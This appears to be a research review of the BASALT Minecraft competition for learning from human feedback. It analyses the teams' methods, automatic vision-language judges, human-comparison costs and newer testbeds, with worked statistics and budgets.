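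BEDD keeps the opponents the same, but new researchers will still have different judges. The test seeds are public, so someone could tune an agent to those worlds, deliberately or not. Milani and colleagues worry that researchers will overfit to these few tasks and mistake the result for general progress.

### Automatic judges

Milani and colleagues proposed automatic evaluation to get quick feedback during development, and hoped that others would use BEDD to build it. The obvious candidate now is a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. Researchers can give it the same task description that a human judge reads, along with frames from the same two videos.

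The most encouraging result comes from Minecraft, where *MCU* (2023) presents an automatic judge that agreed with people 91.5 percent of the time on average across several aspects of performance. It did much better than MineCLIP, an earlier model trained on Minecraft videos. But the test used 236 pairs of videos, apparently only ones where people had picked a winner. In the 2022 BASALT evaluation, 37 percent of answers were draws. With that share of draws, a judge that always picked a winner and matched people on 91.5 percent of the other pairs would agree with them only about 57 percent of the time overall.

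Allowing ties seems to make the problem harder. *BrowserArena* (2025) compares agents that carry out tasks on websites, and lets judges choose either agent or a tie. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the original human judges 68 percent of the time, and o4-mini 58 percent. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79 percent when it saw only a text record of what the agents did. When it saw only the animations, its agreement fell to 48 percent, but it reported more confidence in its answers. The sample is small and both models are old by now, but the result is a reason for caution with BASALT, where judges rely mostly on video.

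More recent evidence comes from AI-generated videos of robots. Judging these requires some of the same skills as judging recordings of agents. In *RoboJudge* (2026), ratings by the best model without special training had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings of the videos' physical plausibility. Some models wrongly judged a task complete because of how the last frames looked. A judge with this weakness might give an agent credit for a natural waterfall that happened to be in its final picture.

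Training on human ratings raised the correlation of RoboJudge's own judge from 0.38, the starting model's score, to 0.65. This suggests that training on BEDD's comparisons could improve a Minecraft judge, though a fair test would require keeping some agents out of the training data.

Perfect agreement with people isn't a reasonable target for a model, because people also disagree with each other. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two human raters gave exactly the same answer in 54 percent of cases when judging the physics of generated robot videos, and in 56 percent when judging whether different camera views were consistent. The raters weren't choosing between two agents, so these percentages don't carry over to BASALT. But anyone who reports how often a model agrees with people should also report how often two people agree on the same videos.

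Comparing agents may avoid the common problem of overly generous scores. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) found that some models gave overly positive scores when they rated other models' answers about videos. This bias cancels out in a comparison if the judge overrates both agents equally, but not if it overrates one kind of agent more, such as one that moves confidently.

### Does an automatic judge bring back the reward function?

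In 2021, Shah and colleagues thought that any measure other than human judgement would probably need a formal specification of the task. Vision-language models have weakened this argument, since researchers can ask a model which of two waterfalls is more beautiful without defining "beautiful" in code.

Still, an automatic judge is a program that scores attempts, so it can serve as a reward function. Suppose it gives the probability *P* that an attempt τ is better than some fixed reference video τ₀. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1, gives

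*R*(τ) − *R*(τ₀) = log(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

The attempt gets a reward of about 2 if *P* is 0.88 and 0 if *P* is 0.5. An agent can train on these rewards just as it would on the output of any other reward model.

Tuning an agent with a vision-language model as the judge avoids the main problem with Atari and MuJoCo, where researchers could tune their algorithms on a true reward that wouldn't exist for a real task. A vision-language model is available for real tasks too, so using one for tuning is legitimate as long as the researcher reports it. BASALT also allows hand-written rewards, and a learned judge is no more of a shortcut than those.

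As with any reward model, an agent trained against an automatic judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the same judge also does the final scoring, those mistakes will look like success. High agreement with people on ordinary videos doesn't rule this out. A better test would have people judge videos of agents that had trained against the automatic judge. BEDD's rules allow automatic evaluation during development but require human judges for the final result.

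## What the BASALT entries taught

Shah hoped that entering BASALT would teach people how algorithms that learn from human feedback behave in practice. The competition ran in 2021 and 2022, and in the second year teams could start from VPT, the pretrained Minecraft model. The table gives the scores of the teams with the most instructive methods. Scores from different years can't be compared.

| Year | Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
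|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Scripts, image classifier, cloned navigation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| 2021 | Obsidian | IQ-Learn | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Imitation with a Q-network | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Baseline | Cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | Scripts, detectors, VPT for walking | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
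| 2022 | UniTeam | Search over demonstrations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | Cloning with weighted actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Baseline | VPT with cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | IQ-Learn plus human comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Imitation plus human comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
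| 2022 | Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 2022 | Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

The 2022 retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives the winner, GoUp, an overall score of 2.09 in the text but 0.73 in the table. GoUp comes first with either score. Its four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. The appendix describes the final score as a sum, so 2.09 may be a slip for 2.91.

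### An accurate reward model that changed nothing

NotYourRL's reward model was more than 80 percent accurate, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The cause was probably the three automatic rules used in place of human judgement, which ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

None of the three rules depends on the task, so they label FindCave clips the same way as MakeWaterfall clips. If the agent stumbles into a cave early in an episode, that clip ranks below a later one of it walking in circles. A clip of a person crossing a field ranks above a clip of the agent pouring its first waterfall.

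The 80 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 60 percent of the pairs compare different kinds of player, such as a person and the agent. A model that recognises the player every time, and guesses on the remaining pairs, will be right in

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

of cases. (The team's actual mix of pairs isn't known, though early in training it always paired the agent's clips with demonstrations.) Shah and colleagues give a similar explanation: the good and bad examples may have been easy to tell apart without saying enough about the task.

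A reward for looking like a person, which is close to what GAIL's discriminator provides, also adds little to an agent that has already learned by copying people. A reward model's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. Its builder could catch it early by asking a person to sort a few dozen of the agent's own clips into successes and failures, and checking whether the model ranks the successes higher.

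### How scripts won in 2021

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how KAIROS tried the learning methods first. Cloning the 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task gave poor policies, and GAIL was infeasible with image observations and the limited computing time. The team then divided each task into smaller ones, learned the parts it could and scripted the rest.

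It labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations, using 12 labels such as "inside a cave", "at the top of a mountain" and "has animals", plus "none". More than half the labels were "none", and only 1.3 percent were "inside a cave", so it sampled the rare labels more often during training. The classifier recognised these situations from the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view.

A second network learned to walk around by cloning the demonstrations, with every action except movement removed. The team also estimated the agent's position from its actions. A player walks at 4.317 metres per second and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so each step forward adds about 0.216 metres. The estimate let the agent return to animals it had seen earlier, but it went wrong whenever an obstacle blocked the agent's path.

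A state machine, which is a program that switches between fixed stages, connected these parts. For MakeWaterfall it worked like this:

1. Walk with the learned policy until the classifier detects a mountain top.
2. Place some blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. Look down and pour the water.
4. Walk forwards, away from the waterfall.
5. Turn around and throw the snowball to take the picture.

KAIROS scripted the pour, which avoided the rare-action problem that held back the cloning baseline. KAIROS scored 2.81 on this task, and no other team scored above 0.21.

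KAIROS won the competition because of that one result. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, against 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL, both of which relied on imitation. The top three were also close enough that another round of judging could have reordered them. So the 2021 results show that a script can be far better than imitation at making waterfalls, but not that scripts were better in general.

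Goecks and colleagues also ran their own comparison. They tested their hybrid agent against an "engineered" version that moved at random instead of using the learned navigation, the cloning baseline, and the recorded human demonstrations. Seven people made 268 comparisons. These are the TrueSkill ratings for how well each completed the task:

| Task | Cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
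| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |

The scripts clearly helped with waterfalls. The benefit of learned navigation is less certain, because each rating has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.5. If the errors are independent, the hybrid agent's lead over the engineered one is never more than about 1.6 standard deviations, and it was behind on houses.

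On MakeWaterfall, judges even preferred the hybrid agent to the human demonstrations in 70 percent of direct matches. But Goecks and colleagues point out that the demonstrators were not always able or willing to do the task as described. The two experts in the 2022 evaluation scored 1.94 and 2.42 on this task, well above that year's best agent.

Judges also rated the cloned agent the least human-like of the four, below even the engineered agent with its random movements. Goecks and colleagues say the hybrid agent did better than the cloned one because a script got it out of water, where the cloned agent could get stuck. An agent trained only to copy people may look less like a person than one that follows a few sensible rules.

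### Better detectors in 2022

GoUp won the second competition with a similar design. The team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. VPT, fine-tuned on the FindCave demonstrations, controlled the walking. Detectors found the target, and scripts handled most of the rest.

GoUp's detectors needed fewer than a third as many images as the KAIROS classifier. GoUp labelled 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. Before the agent built anything, a script checked that the ground really was flat by taking some actions and comparing the images before and after. The script could also dig or place blocks to level the site, and if that failed, the agent looked for another.

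To build a house, the agent ran separate scripts for the pillars, walls and doors. It used the Hough transform, a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image, to keep itself lined up.

GoUp scored highest on every task except FindCave. About 80 percent of its total score came from the waterfall and house tasks, where a script can handle most of the steps once the agent has found a good site. Much less of FindCave can be scripted, and UniTeam scored higher than GoUp on it without using a cave detector.

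### Memory, idle steps and rare actions

The teams that relied on imitation often credited their results to small changes in training. Obsidian used IQ-Learn on all four tasks, with no extra labels and few changes between tasks. An LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps, was crucial to its approach. It helped the agent swim, which requires repeating the same action for many steps.

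Memory mattered even more on the waterfall task. An agent that sees only the current image has no record of whether it has already poured its water, so it has no basis for choosing between climbing further and taking the picture. With the LSTM, Obsidian's agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode. Shah and colleagues report that this often determined whether the agent succeeded. Training on longer sequences also helped most on this task.

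Obsidian also removed every step in which the demonstrator did nothing. If a player pauses for 40 steps to look at a view and then walks on, 40 of the 41 examples with nearly the same image teach the agent to wait. An agent that has no memory and always picks the most probable action will wait, see the same view again and wait forever. Milani and colleagues later removed idle steps in the training code they released with BEDD.

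NotYourRL instead gave the agent far fewer actions to choose between. It removed sneaking, sprinting and pointless combinations such as walking forwards and backwards at once, and limited camera movements to a few fixed sizes.

The voggite entry is encouraging for a beginner because one person wrote all the code. In *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, Ishida (2024) reports that he was the main contributor, with guidance and ideas from his doctoral supervisor, and that they finished third out of 63 teams. He ran VPT once over all the demonstrations and saved its internal description of each situation, so that he could train a small policy on these descriptions without rerunning the large network for every experiment. Milani and colleagues adopted a similar approach for BEDD.

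Giving rare actions more weight and hand-coding some changes of behaviour also seem to have helped. Ishida says the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs. Voggite scored 0.43 on that task, against −0.23 for the baseline, but did no better than the baseline on animal pens.

It is hard to know how much any of these details contributed. Few teams reported results with parts of their system removed, as KAIROS did. Shah and colleagues suspect that the 2021 competition attracted fewer entrants than its sister competition, which had a reward function, partly because it was difficult to judge whether a change had helped. Even the easiest task was hard enough to slow down experiments. A newcomer should treat the teams' explanations as good ideas to test, and plan for the human comparisons this requires.

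### Copying from a similar situation

UniTeam used the demonstrations without training a new policy. Its agent searched them for a situation similar to its own and copied what the person did next.

To compare situations, the team used VPT to turn each one into a list of numbers. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which builds on this idea, explains that VPT first converts an image into 1,024 numbers and then combines them with information from the previous 128 frames. The distance between two situations is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. With only three numbers, for example, an agent at (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) is

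0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2

away from a recording at (0.3, 0.8, 0.1), but 1.8 away from one at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). It would copy the first.

The agent keeps copying the same recording while the two situations remain similar. It searches again when the distance between them passes a threshold, or after 128 steps (about six seconds of play).

This was the best method for finding caves in 2022, but it scored close to zero on the other tasks. A likely reason is that small differences from the demonstration matter less for walking than for building. An agent standing one block to the left of where the demonstrator stood can still copy her walk across a field, but if it copies her wall, the wall may end up in the wrong place.

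UniTeam's members continued to work on the method. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) report that the method performed comparably to trained models. Its main advantage is that a researcher can give the agent a new task by replacing the demonstrations, without further training.

### Learning from comparisons in 2022

KAIROS, which won in 2021, returned in 2022 with Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), which combines IQ-Learn with human comparisons. This method was much closer to what the organisers had in mind, but the team finished ninth, scoring slightly below the cloning baseline.

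Milani and colleagues don't say why PIQL scored so low, but the limited human feedback may have contributed. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, or two and a half hours per task. That would be enough for 1,800 comparisons at five seconds each, the slower end of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured with very short clips. BASALT's judges took about five minutes to watch two full videos and fill in the form, and at that pace there would be time for only 30 comparisons. PIQL also had to learn by playing a slow game while balancing several training objectives, any of which could have been badly weighted.

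KABasalt's difficulties are better documented. The team wanted to train VPT by imitation and then improve it with a reward model learned from comparisons. Its main achievement was connecting VPT to two existing code libraries, one for imitation and reward learning and the other for reinforcement learning. The team had to write compatible versions of the policies and reward models because the libraries required a different form from VPT's. It was still adding features after the competition, so the low score is weak evidence of how well the finished method would work.

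The organisers had expected a conflict between winning and doing the research they wanted to encourage. They allowed any method, but their advisers also awarded prizes for research contributions. Two advisers chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, one chose KAIROS and none chose GoUp. For future competitions, Milani and colleagues recommend supplying several different baselines so that a team interested in comparisons, for example, can start from working code.

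The BASALT entries never tested human comparisons well. Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams in 2021 used human feedback during training, and in 2022 the two prize-winning teams that aimed to use comparisons finished near the baseline. The most successful feedback beyond demonstrations was much simpler, with people labeling single images as showing a cave, an animal or flat ground.

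### Results from 2026

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports new results on all four tasks. It presents an agent called Mirror and compares it with several of the 2022 entries and some newer agents.

Mirror has two parts. The first is a video planner, which takes what the agent has seen so far and generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. The second predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce what the video shows. It starts untrained, so its first predictions are mostly wrong, but each attempt provides an example of what an action does. As it learns from these examples, the agent follows the plans more closely and reaches situations where it can learn more.

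Unlike VPT, Mirror doesn't need recorded key presses, although its planner still learns from videos of people doing each task. The planner also makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up, which helps the agent recover from mistakes instead of drifting further from the demonstrations.

The table shows how often each agent completed the task. Each agent's percentages correspond to eleven attempts per task, so one attempt is worth about nine percentage points.

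| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded actions | UniTeam | GoUp | KAIROS (2022) | VPT with cloning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 27% | 27% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Mirror needed only five hours of practice in the game to get its results on caves and waterfalls. Ryu and colleagues also tested JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, two agents from 2025 that use vision-language models. JARVIS-VLA found caves in 36 percent of attempts and OpenHA in 45 percent, but both failed completely at the other three tasks.

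Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to complete MakeWaterfall using only learned behaviour. Obsidian's 2021 agent may have done so earlier, since the description of its LSTM implies that the agent sometimes succeeded. However, it had an easier interface and a hand-set threshold for ending the episode.

These are success rates, so a more beautiful waterfall doesn't score higher. Nobody appears to have tested an agent from 2025 or 2026 with BASALT's own evaluation, in which people compare videos and TrueSkill rates the agents. The two kinds of score mostly agree about FindCave, which is reassuring. The judges in 2022 also ranked UniTeam first and GoUp second, with KAIROS and the cloning baseline well behind.

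### Were heuristics enough?

When Shah announced BASALT, a commenter objected to the rule allowing hand-written rewards and heuristics. The commenter could imagine making a waterfall without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The commenter thought such methods might do well on BASALT but fail on harder tasks, such as following arbitrary instructions.

Shah conceded that the tasks might be simple enough for heuristics, but he predicted that learning from demonstrations would be the faster route.

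The winning entries are good evidence for the commenter's view. Both used scripts for the steps that imitation handled worst. The strongest evidence comes from BuildVillageHouse, which the organisers had designed as the hardest task. When Ryu and colleagues tested agents on it, GoUp's scripts succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, while none of the learned agents built an acceptable house. Four years after the competition, learning from demonstrations was still not the faster approach.

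In Shah's defence, neither winner used heuristics alone. Both learned to walk from demonstrations, and both needed thousands of labelled images to recognise things their developers couldn't define in code. These labels count as human feedback in Shah's broad sense. GoUp also scored far below people, even on houses, where the judges' scores were 1.11 for GoUp and about 2.3 for the two experts. An agent that reliably builds a house can still build a much worse one than a person would.

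The commenter's forecast has held up better so far, at least for building. Learning has caught up on waterfalls and moved ahead on caves. But Mirror's planner still can't build a pen or a house, even with 14 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as VPT. The other half of the forecast, that scripts would fail on harder tasks, is still plausible. GoUp had to write new building scripts for each task, and an agent that takes arbitrary instructions could need an unlimited number of them.

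Scripts may start to fail at the animal pen task. It is the easiest of the four tasks to turn into a checklist, but GoUp completed it in only 18 percent of attempts. A fixed sequence of actions can work for a house because it stays where the agent puts it, but animals wander off. The agent has to find two of the same kind, lead them into the pen and get out without letting them escape.

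## What a first project costs in compute, data and human time

Shah's claim that a BASALT project needs only modest resources is true for training, at least with the simplest methods. His evidence was the organisers' cloning baseline, which trained in a couple of hours on a single GPU. Paying people to judge the agents can easily cost more than training them. Newcomers also now start from demonstrations and a pretrained model that other people paid for.

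### Training within the competition's limits

The organisers had to limit how much computing and human feedback each team could use in training, because they retrained the top entries to check for cheating. They also wanted to stop the prize from going to whichever team trained the largest network with the most feedback. In the competition proposal, Shah and colleagues suggested roughly $100 of computing and five hours of feedback for each task. The final limits were four days of computing and ten hours of feedback, which teams could divide among the four tasks as they liked.

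For the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues specify a machine with one Nvidia Tesla K80 GPU, 12 processor cores and 56 GB of memory. The K80 came out in 2014, so it was already old. Teams could add at most 30 MB of data and public models to what the organisers supplied, so they could not add large public models.

Cloning should fit these limits easily, but GAIL might not, because the agent has to practise in the game. Shah guessed that GAIL would take a day or two. If he meant for one task, all four tasks would take four to eight days.

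Reinforcement learning on top of VPT can take far more compute. Baker and colleagues trained their diamond-pickaxe agent on about 14 billion frames, or 22 years of play at normal speed. One copy of Minecraft running at that speed produces about 7 million frames in four days. An entrant could run several copies at once, but not the roughly 2,000 needed to produce 14 billion frames in that time.

### A budget for one project

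Suppose a newcomer has changed the cloning baseline and added human feedback, and wants to know whether her agent now makes better waterfalls. She uses the released demonstrations and VPT, so she pays for neither. To leave room for failed runs, her budget is 96 hours on one GPU, which spends the competition's entire four days on a single task. GPU prices depend on the chip and the provider, so let *p* be the price per hour in dollars.

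According to Milani and colleagues, the organisers paid demonstrators $20 an hour and judges $3.75 per comparison. The organisers had expected a comparison to take 15 minutes, which would have meant $15 an hour, but judges took just over five minutes on average and so earned about $44 an hour.

The number of comparisons she needs depends on how much better the new agent is. Suppose that when judges pick a winner, they pick the new agent over the old one 60 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs about

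((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

comparisons with a winner. In 2022, 31 percent of the answers for MakeWaterfall were draws, so she would have to pay for 194 / 0.69 ≈ 281 comparisons.

She also wants to place her agent among the 17 players in BEDD. Its 682 waterfall comparisons each involve two players, so the average player appears in about 80. She would need a similar number of comparisons involving her agent to rate it about as precisely.

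| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, including failed runs | 96 GPU-hours | *p* per hour | 96*p* |
| Human feedback during training | 10 hours | $20 per hour | $200 |
| New agent against old agent | 281 comparisons | $3.75 each | $1,054 |
| New agent against BEDD's players | 80 comparisons | $3.75 each | $300 |
| **All human labour** | | | **$1,554** |

Training would cost as much as the human labour only if the GPU cost about $16 an hour. Amazon's fee for using its workers would also make the real labour bill a little higher. When Baker and colleagues paid people a cent each to label images, the fees doubled the cost.

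A bigger improvement is much cheaper to detect. If judges preferred the new agent 75 percent of the time, 42 comparisons would be enough, for about $158. But if 80 percent of the answers were draws, as in 2021, detecting the 60 percent preference would take 970 comparisons and cost more than $3,600. A beginner with little money is therefore better off trying changes that could make an obvious difference than fine adjustments, whose effects cost more to measure.

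She could save money by judging the videos herself, but 281 comparisons would take about 24 hours at the judges' pace, and she would probably recognise her own agent. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but BEDD has only eleven test worlds for this task, so reaching 281 would mean asking about 25 people to judge each pair of videos. More judges wouldn't correct for luck, such as the new agent starting near a good cliff in several of those worlds. Recording both agents in many more worlds would, and it would take only computing time.

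The organisers also underestimated the cost of judging. In 2021 they expected to spend about $100 per submission. The 3,049 valid comparisons in 2022 cost $3.75 each, or about $11,400 in total, which is about $670 for each of the 17 players. Even at $15 an hour for the judges' 273 hours of work, the cost would have been about $240 per player.

Labelling single images is cheaper. GoUp, the 2022 winner, labelled 25,750 images to train its detectors. At Baker and colleagues' rate of a cent per image, that would cost about $260 before fees, and at five seconds per image it would take 36 hours. Marking where a cave or an animal is takes longer than choosing a category, so the true cost and time would be higher. A team could do this work itself in a week without paying anyone.

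### What other people paid for

OpenAI sponsored the 2022 demonstrations. The organisers allocated $10,000 to pay 20 contractors, and three members of the BASALT team recorded some demonstrations themselves. The waterfall recordings alone last 97 hours and would cost $1,940 at the contractors' rate, which is more than all the human labour in the budget above.

(The 2022 retrospective says that the organisers released over 600 hours of demonstrations, but BEDD's figure of 361 is probably right. It matches 26 million recorded steps at 20 steps per second, and 600 hours at $20 would have exceeded the $10,000.)

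A newcomer who invents her own task could start with a much smaller set, like the one entrants had in 2021. Recording eighty waterfall demonstrations of average length takes less than two hours, so they would cost under $40.

She couldn't replace VPT so cheaply. Baker and colleagues trained the main model for about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs:

9 days × 24 hours × 720 GPUs ≈ 155,500 GPU-hours.

| | Limit for a 2022 entrant | VPT |
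|---|---|---|
| GPUs | One K80 | 720 V100s |
| Training time | 4 days | About 9 days |
| GPU-hours | 96 | About 155,500 |
| Human time | 10 hours of feedback | About 4,500 hours of recorded play |

VPT's main training run used about 1,600 times as many GPU-hours as an entrant could, and would have taken almost 18 years on a single V100. The real difference in compute was larger, because VPT's V100s were faster than the entrants' K80s. These figures leave out VPT's smaller experiments and later reinforcement learning.

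The recorded play cost about $90,000, but the researchers spent about $160,000 on contractors in total because some recordings had bugs and others were for ideas they dropped. They estimate that $2,000 of recordings would have been enough for most of their results. Paying contractors to play for 70,000 hours instead of using online videos would have cost $1.4 million.

OpenAI released VPT for free, so a beginner pays for none of this. That saving is available only where someone has already released a suitable model. A beginner studying the same questions in another game may have to use small networks and simple tasks, or find a different pretrained model. Recent progress on BASALT also relies on large models, such as Mirror's video planner.

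### Was compute the barrier in 2021?

In 2021, the organisers offered $500 computing grants to participants who said they lacked the resources to take part. Of the roughly 300 people who had registered, 27 applied and 26 received a grant, according to Shah and colleagues. For the project budgeted above, $500 would pay for either all the computing, at up to $5.20 an hour, or only a third of the human labour.

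Even with the grants, only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. About five teams used a method of their own, while the rest modified or extended the baseline code. So a shortage of compute probably isn't why most registered participants didn't finish. But some people might never have registered because they assumed they would need an expensive machine.

MineRL Diamond, BASALT's sister competition, ran in the same year and used the same game, but its agents had to obtain a diamond and received a reward for their progress. It had about 450 registered participants and 1,190 submissions. BASALT had two thirds as many participants but only 271 submissions, less than a quarter as many.

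Diamond's entrants ran the same slow game and also had limited compute, so compute is unlikely to explain the difference. Diamond's automatic scoring of each new agent may partly explain it. BASALT's organisers asked teams for comparisons, which they expected to take one or two hours for each later submission. Teams had less reason to keep submitting when each attempt took more time and the public leaderboard was unreliable.

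Shah and colleagues say the exact causes are hard to know, but they suspect that the submission system was too difficult to use, especially with four separate tasks, and some participants told them that the competition's main page was confusing. The other causes they suspect are the unreliable leaderboard and the slow, uncertain experiments that teams had to run even on FindCave. They don't include computing. The organisers recommended easier installation, better tutorials and more baselines for future competitions, which suggests that setting up the software was a problem too.

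Limits on compute and human time affected which methods teams used. KAIROS gave up on GAIL, for example, and NotYourRL did without human comparisons. A beginner could enter, but might not have the resources to test the method that most interested her.

### Did an easier start help in 2022?

The 2022 competition added an introductory track with a reward function. The agent had to make a diamond shovel and earned rewards for each step towards it. The organisers ran each agent 20 times and kept only its best score, because the track was meant to teach people the software rather than to find the best agent.

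A newcomer could do well there with a model that somebody else had trained. One of the released VPT models obtained a diamond in about 20 percent of attempts, so its chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts was

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

It would then have only the shovel left to craft. Participation went up:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Individuals | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
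| Submissions per team | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Teams above the baseline on the final leaderboard | 7 | 8 |

Milani and colleagues attribute the extra submissions partly to the introductory track. Each team submitted only slightly more often than before, so most of the increase came from having more teams. This would make sense if the track made starting easier but did little to speed up work on the main tasks.

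The number of teams that beat the baseline barely changed, from 7 in 2021 to 8 in 2022, according to their scores. The retrospective reports 10 and 11, but those are the numbers of teams listed on the two leaderboards, including those below the baseline. The 2022 baseline started from VPT and was probably harder to beat, so entries may have improved more than these counts suggest.

Milani and colleagues also cite activity on MineRL's Discord chat server as a sign of growing interest, but messages fell from 7,047 in 2021 to 5,800 in 2022, and new users fell from 955 to 731. The 2021 figures include people who came for Diamond, so the fall doesn't show that interest in BASALT declined.

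These statistics don't measure how much participants learned. The best evidence of that is informal. Some 2021 participants wrote to thank the organisers because the competition had encouraged them to learn about programming and machine learning.

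## Testbeds open to a newcomer in 2026

Someone starting today has more options than the BASALT entrants did in 2021. They can train simulated robots on existing human comparisons, work in Minecraft as those entrants did, or tune a small language model. Before choosing, they should check whether the environment already contains the goal, whether the feedback comes from people, what a run costs, and whether the code still works.

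### Robots and cars judged by a hundred people

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to judge clips from 30 control tasks. The tasks include Hopper and other MuJoCo robots, a simulated hand, five Atari games and three driving scenes. The dataset covers more than 15 million steps but only about 62,000 pairs of clips, because one pair can contain 400 steps.

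Most tasks have 2,000 comparisons. A person spending ten seconds on each could make that many in under six hours, which would cost about $110 at the $20 an hour that BASALT paid its demonstrators. A newcomer can use the released comparisons for free.

She also doesn't need to run the simulator during training, because Yuan and colleagues use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. A reward model learns from the workers' comparisons and gives every recorded step a reward. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on the recordings and their rewards. Yuan and colleagues repeated this with labels from a simulated teacher and with the true reward. The table shows average scores on nine MuJoCo datasets, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert.

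| Algorithm | Reward model | True reward | Simulated teacher | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple network | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple network | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

(Three of the nine true-reward scores behind TD3BC's average are identical to IQL's, down to the standard deviation, so that average may contain a copying error.)

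With IQL, labels from people and labels from a program led to almost the same results. With TD3BC, labels from people led to much worse results than the program's labels with one reward model and better results with the other. A beginner who tried only one combination of algorithm and reward model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about human feedback.

On Atari, Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat simulated ones. Crowd labels gave a higher average score in all five games, but the gaps in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are small compared with the variation between the three runs. The clearest gap is in Breakout, where crowd labels gave 33.5 points and simulated labels gave 3.0, though the true reward gave 79.9.

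The driving tasks come closer to Shah's idea of realism, because a good driving reward is hard to write. The researchers revised theirs several times and ended up with eight parts, including 20 points for arriving, a 40-point penalty for a collision and a 1-point penalty for changing lanes. Agents trained on crowd labels succeeded in 71 percent of attempts on average, compared with 70 percent for agents trained on the hand-written reward. The crowd-trained agents did better on left turns, by 70 percent to 53, but worse on the other two tasks.

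But the workers had little freedom to express their own preferences. Their instructions for the straight-road driving tasks told them to check first whether each car had arrived or crashed, then whether one was more than 3 metres per second faster, and then the lanes. For Breakout, they were told to prefer the clip that scored more. These rules leave about as little to judgement as the ones Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors.

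Yuan and colleagues also gave the workers five examples with expert explanations, and discarded labels from workers who disagreed too often with an expert test set. Together, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98 percent on a sample of left turns. This is good quality control, but it removes real differences of opinion along with mistakes.

In offline training, an agent may score well just by imitating the recordings if they show competent behaviour. Yuan and colleagues avoided the expert Atari recordings for this reason. A newcomer can test for this problem on other datasets by shuffling the human labels and training again. If the score barely falls, the labels weren't contributing much.

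### Tasks without a score

The part of *Uni-RLHF* closest to BASALT is a small demonstration in its appendix. The researchers wanted a simulated two-legged robot to do repeated front flips, but they had no reward function for this. The agent first explored on its own for 20,000 steps. Then the software picked 20 new pairs of clips every 10,000 steps, and people compared them through a website while training continued. The reward model retrained after every 50 answers.

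The robot learned to flip after 200 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed 900 for their backflip, but they used a different robot and no exploration phase, so the newer method isn't necessarily more efficient.

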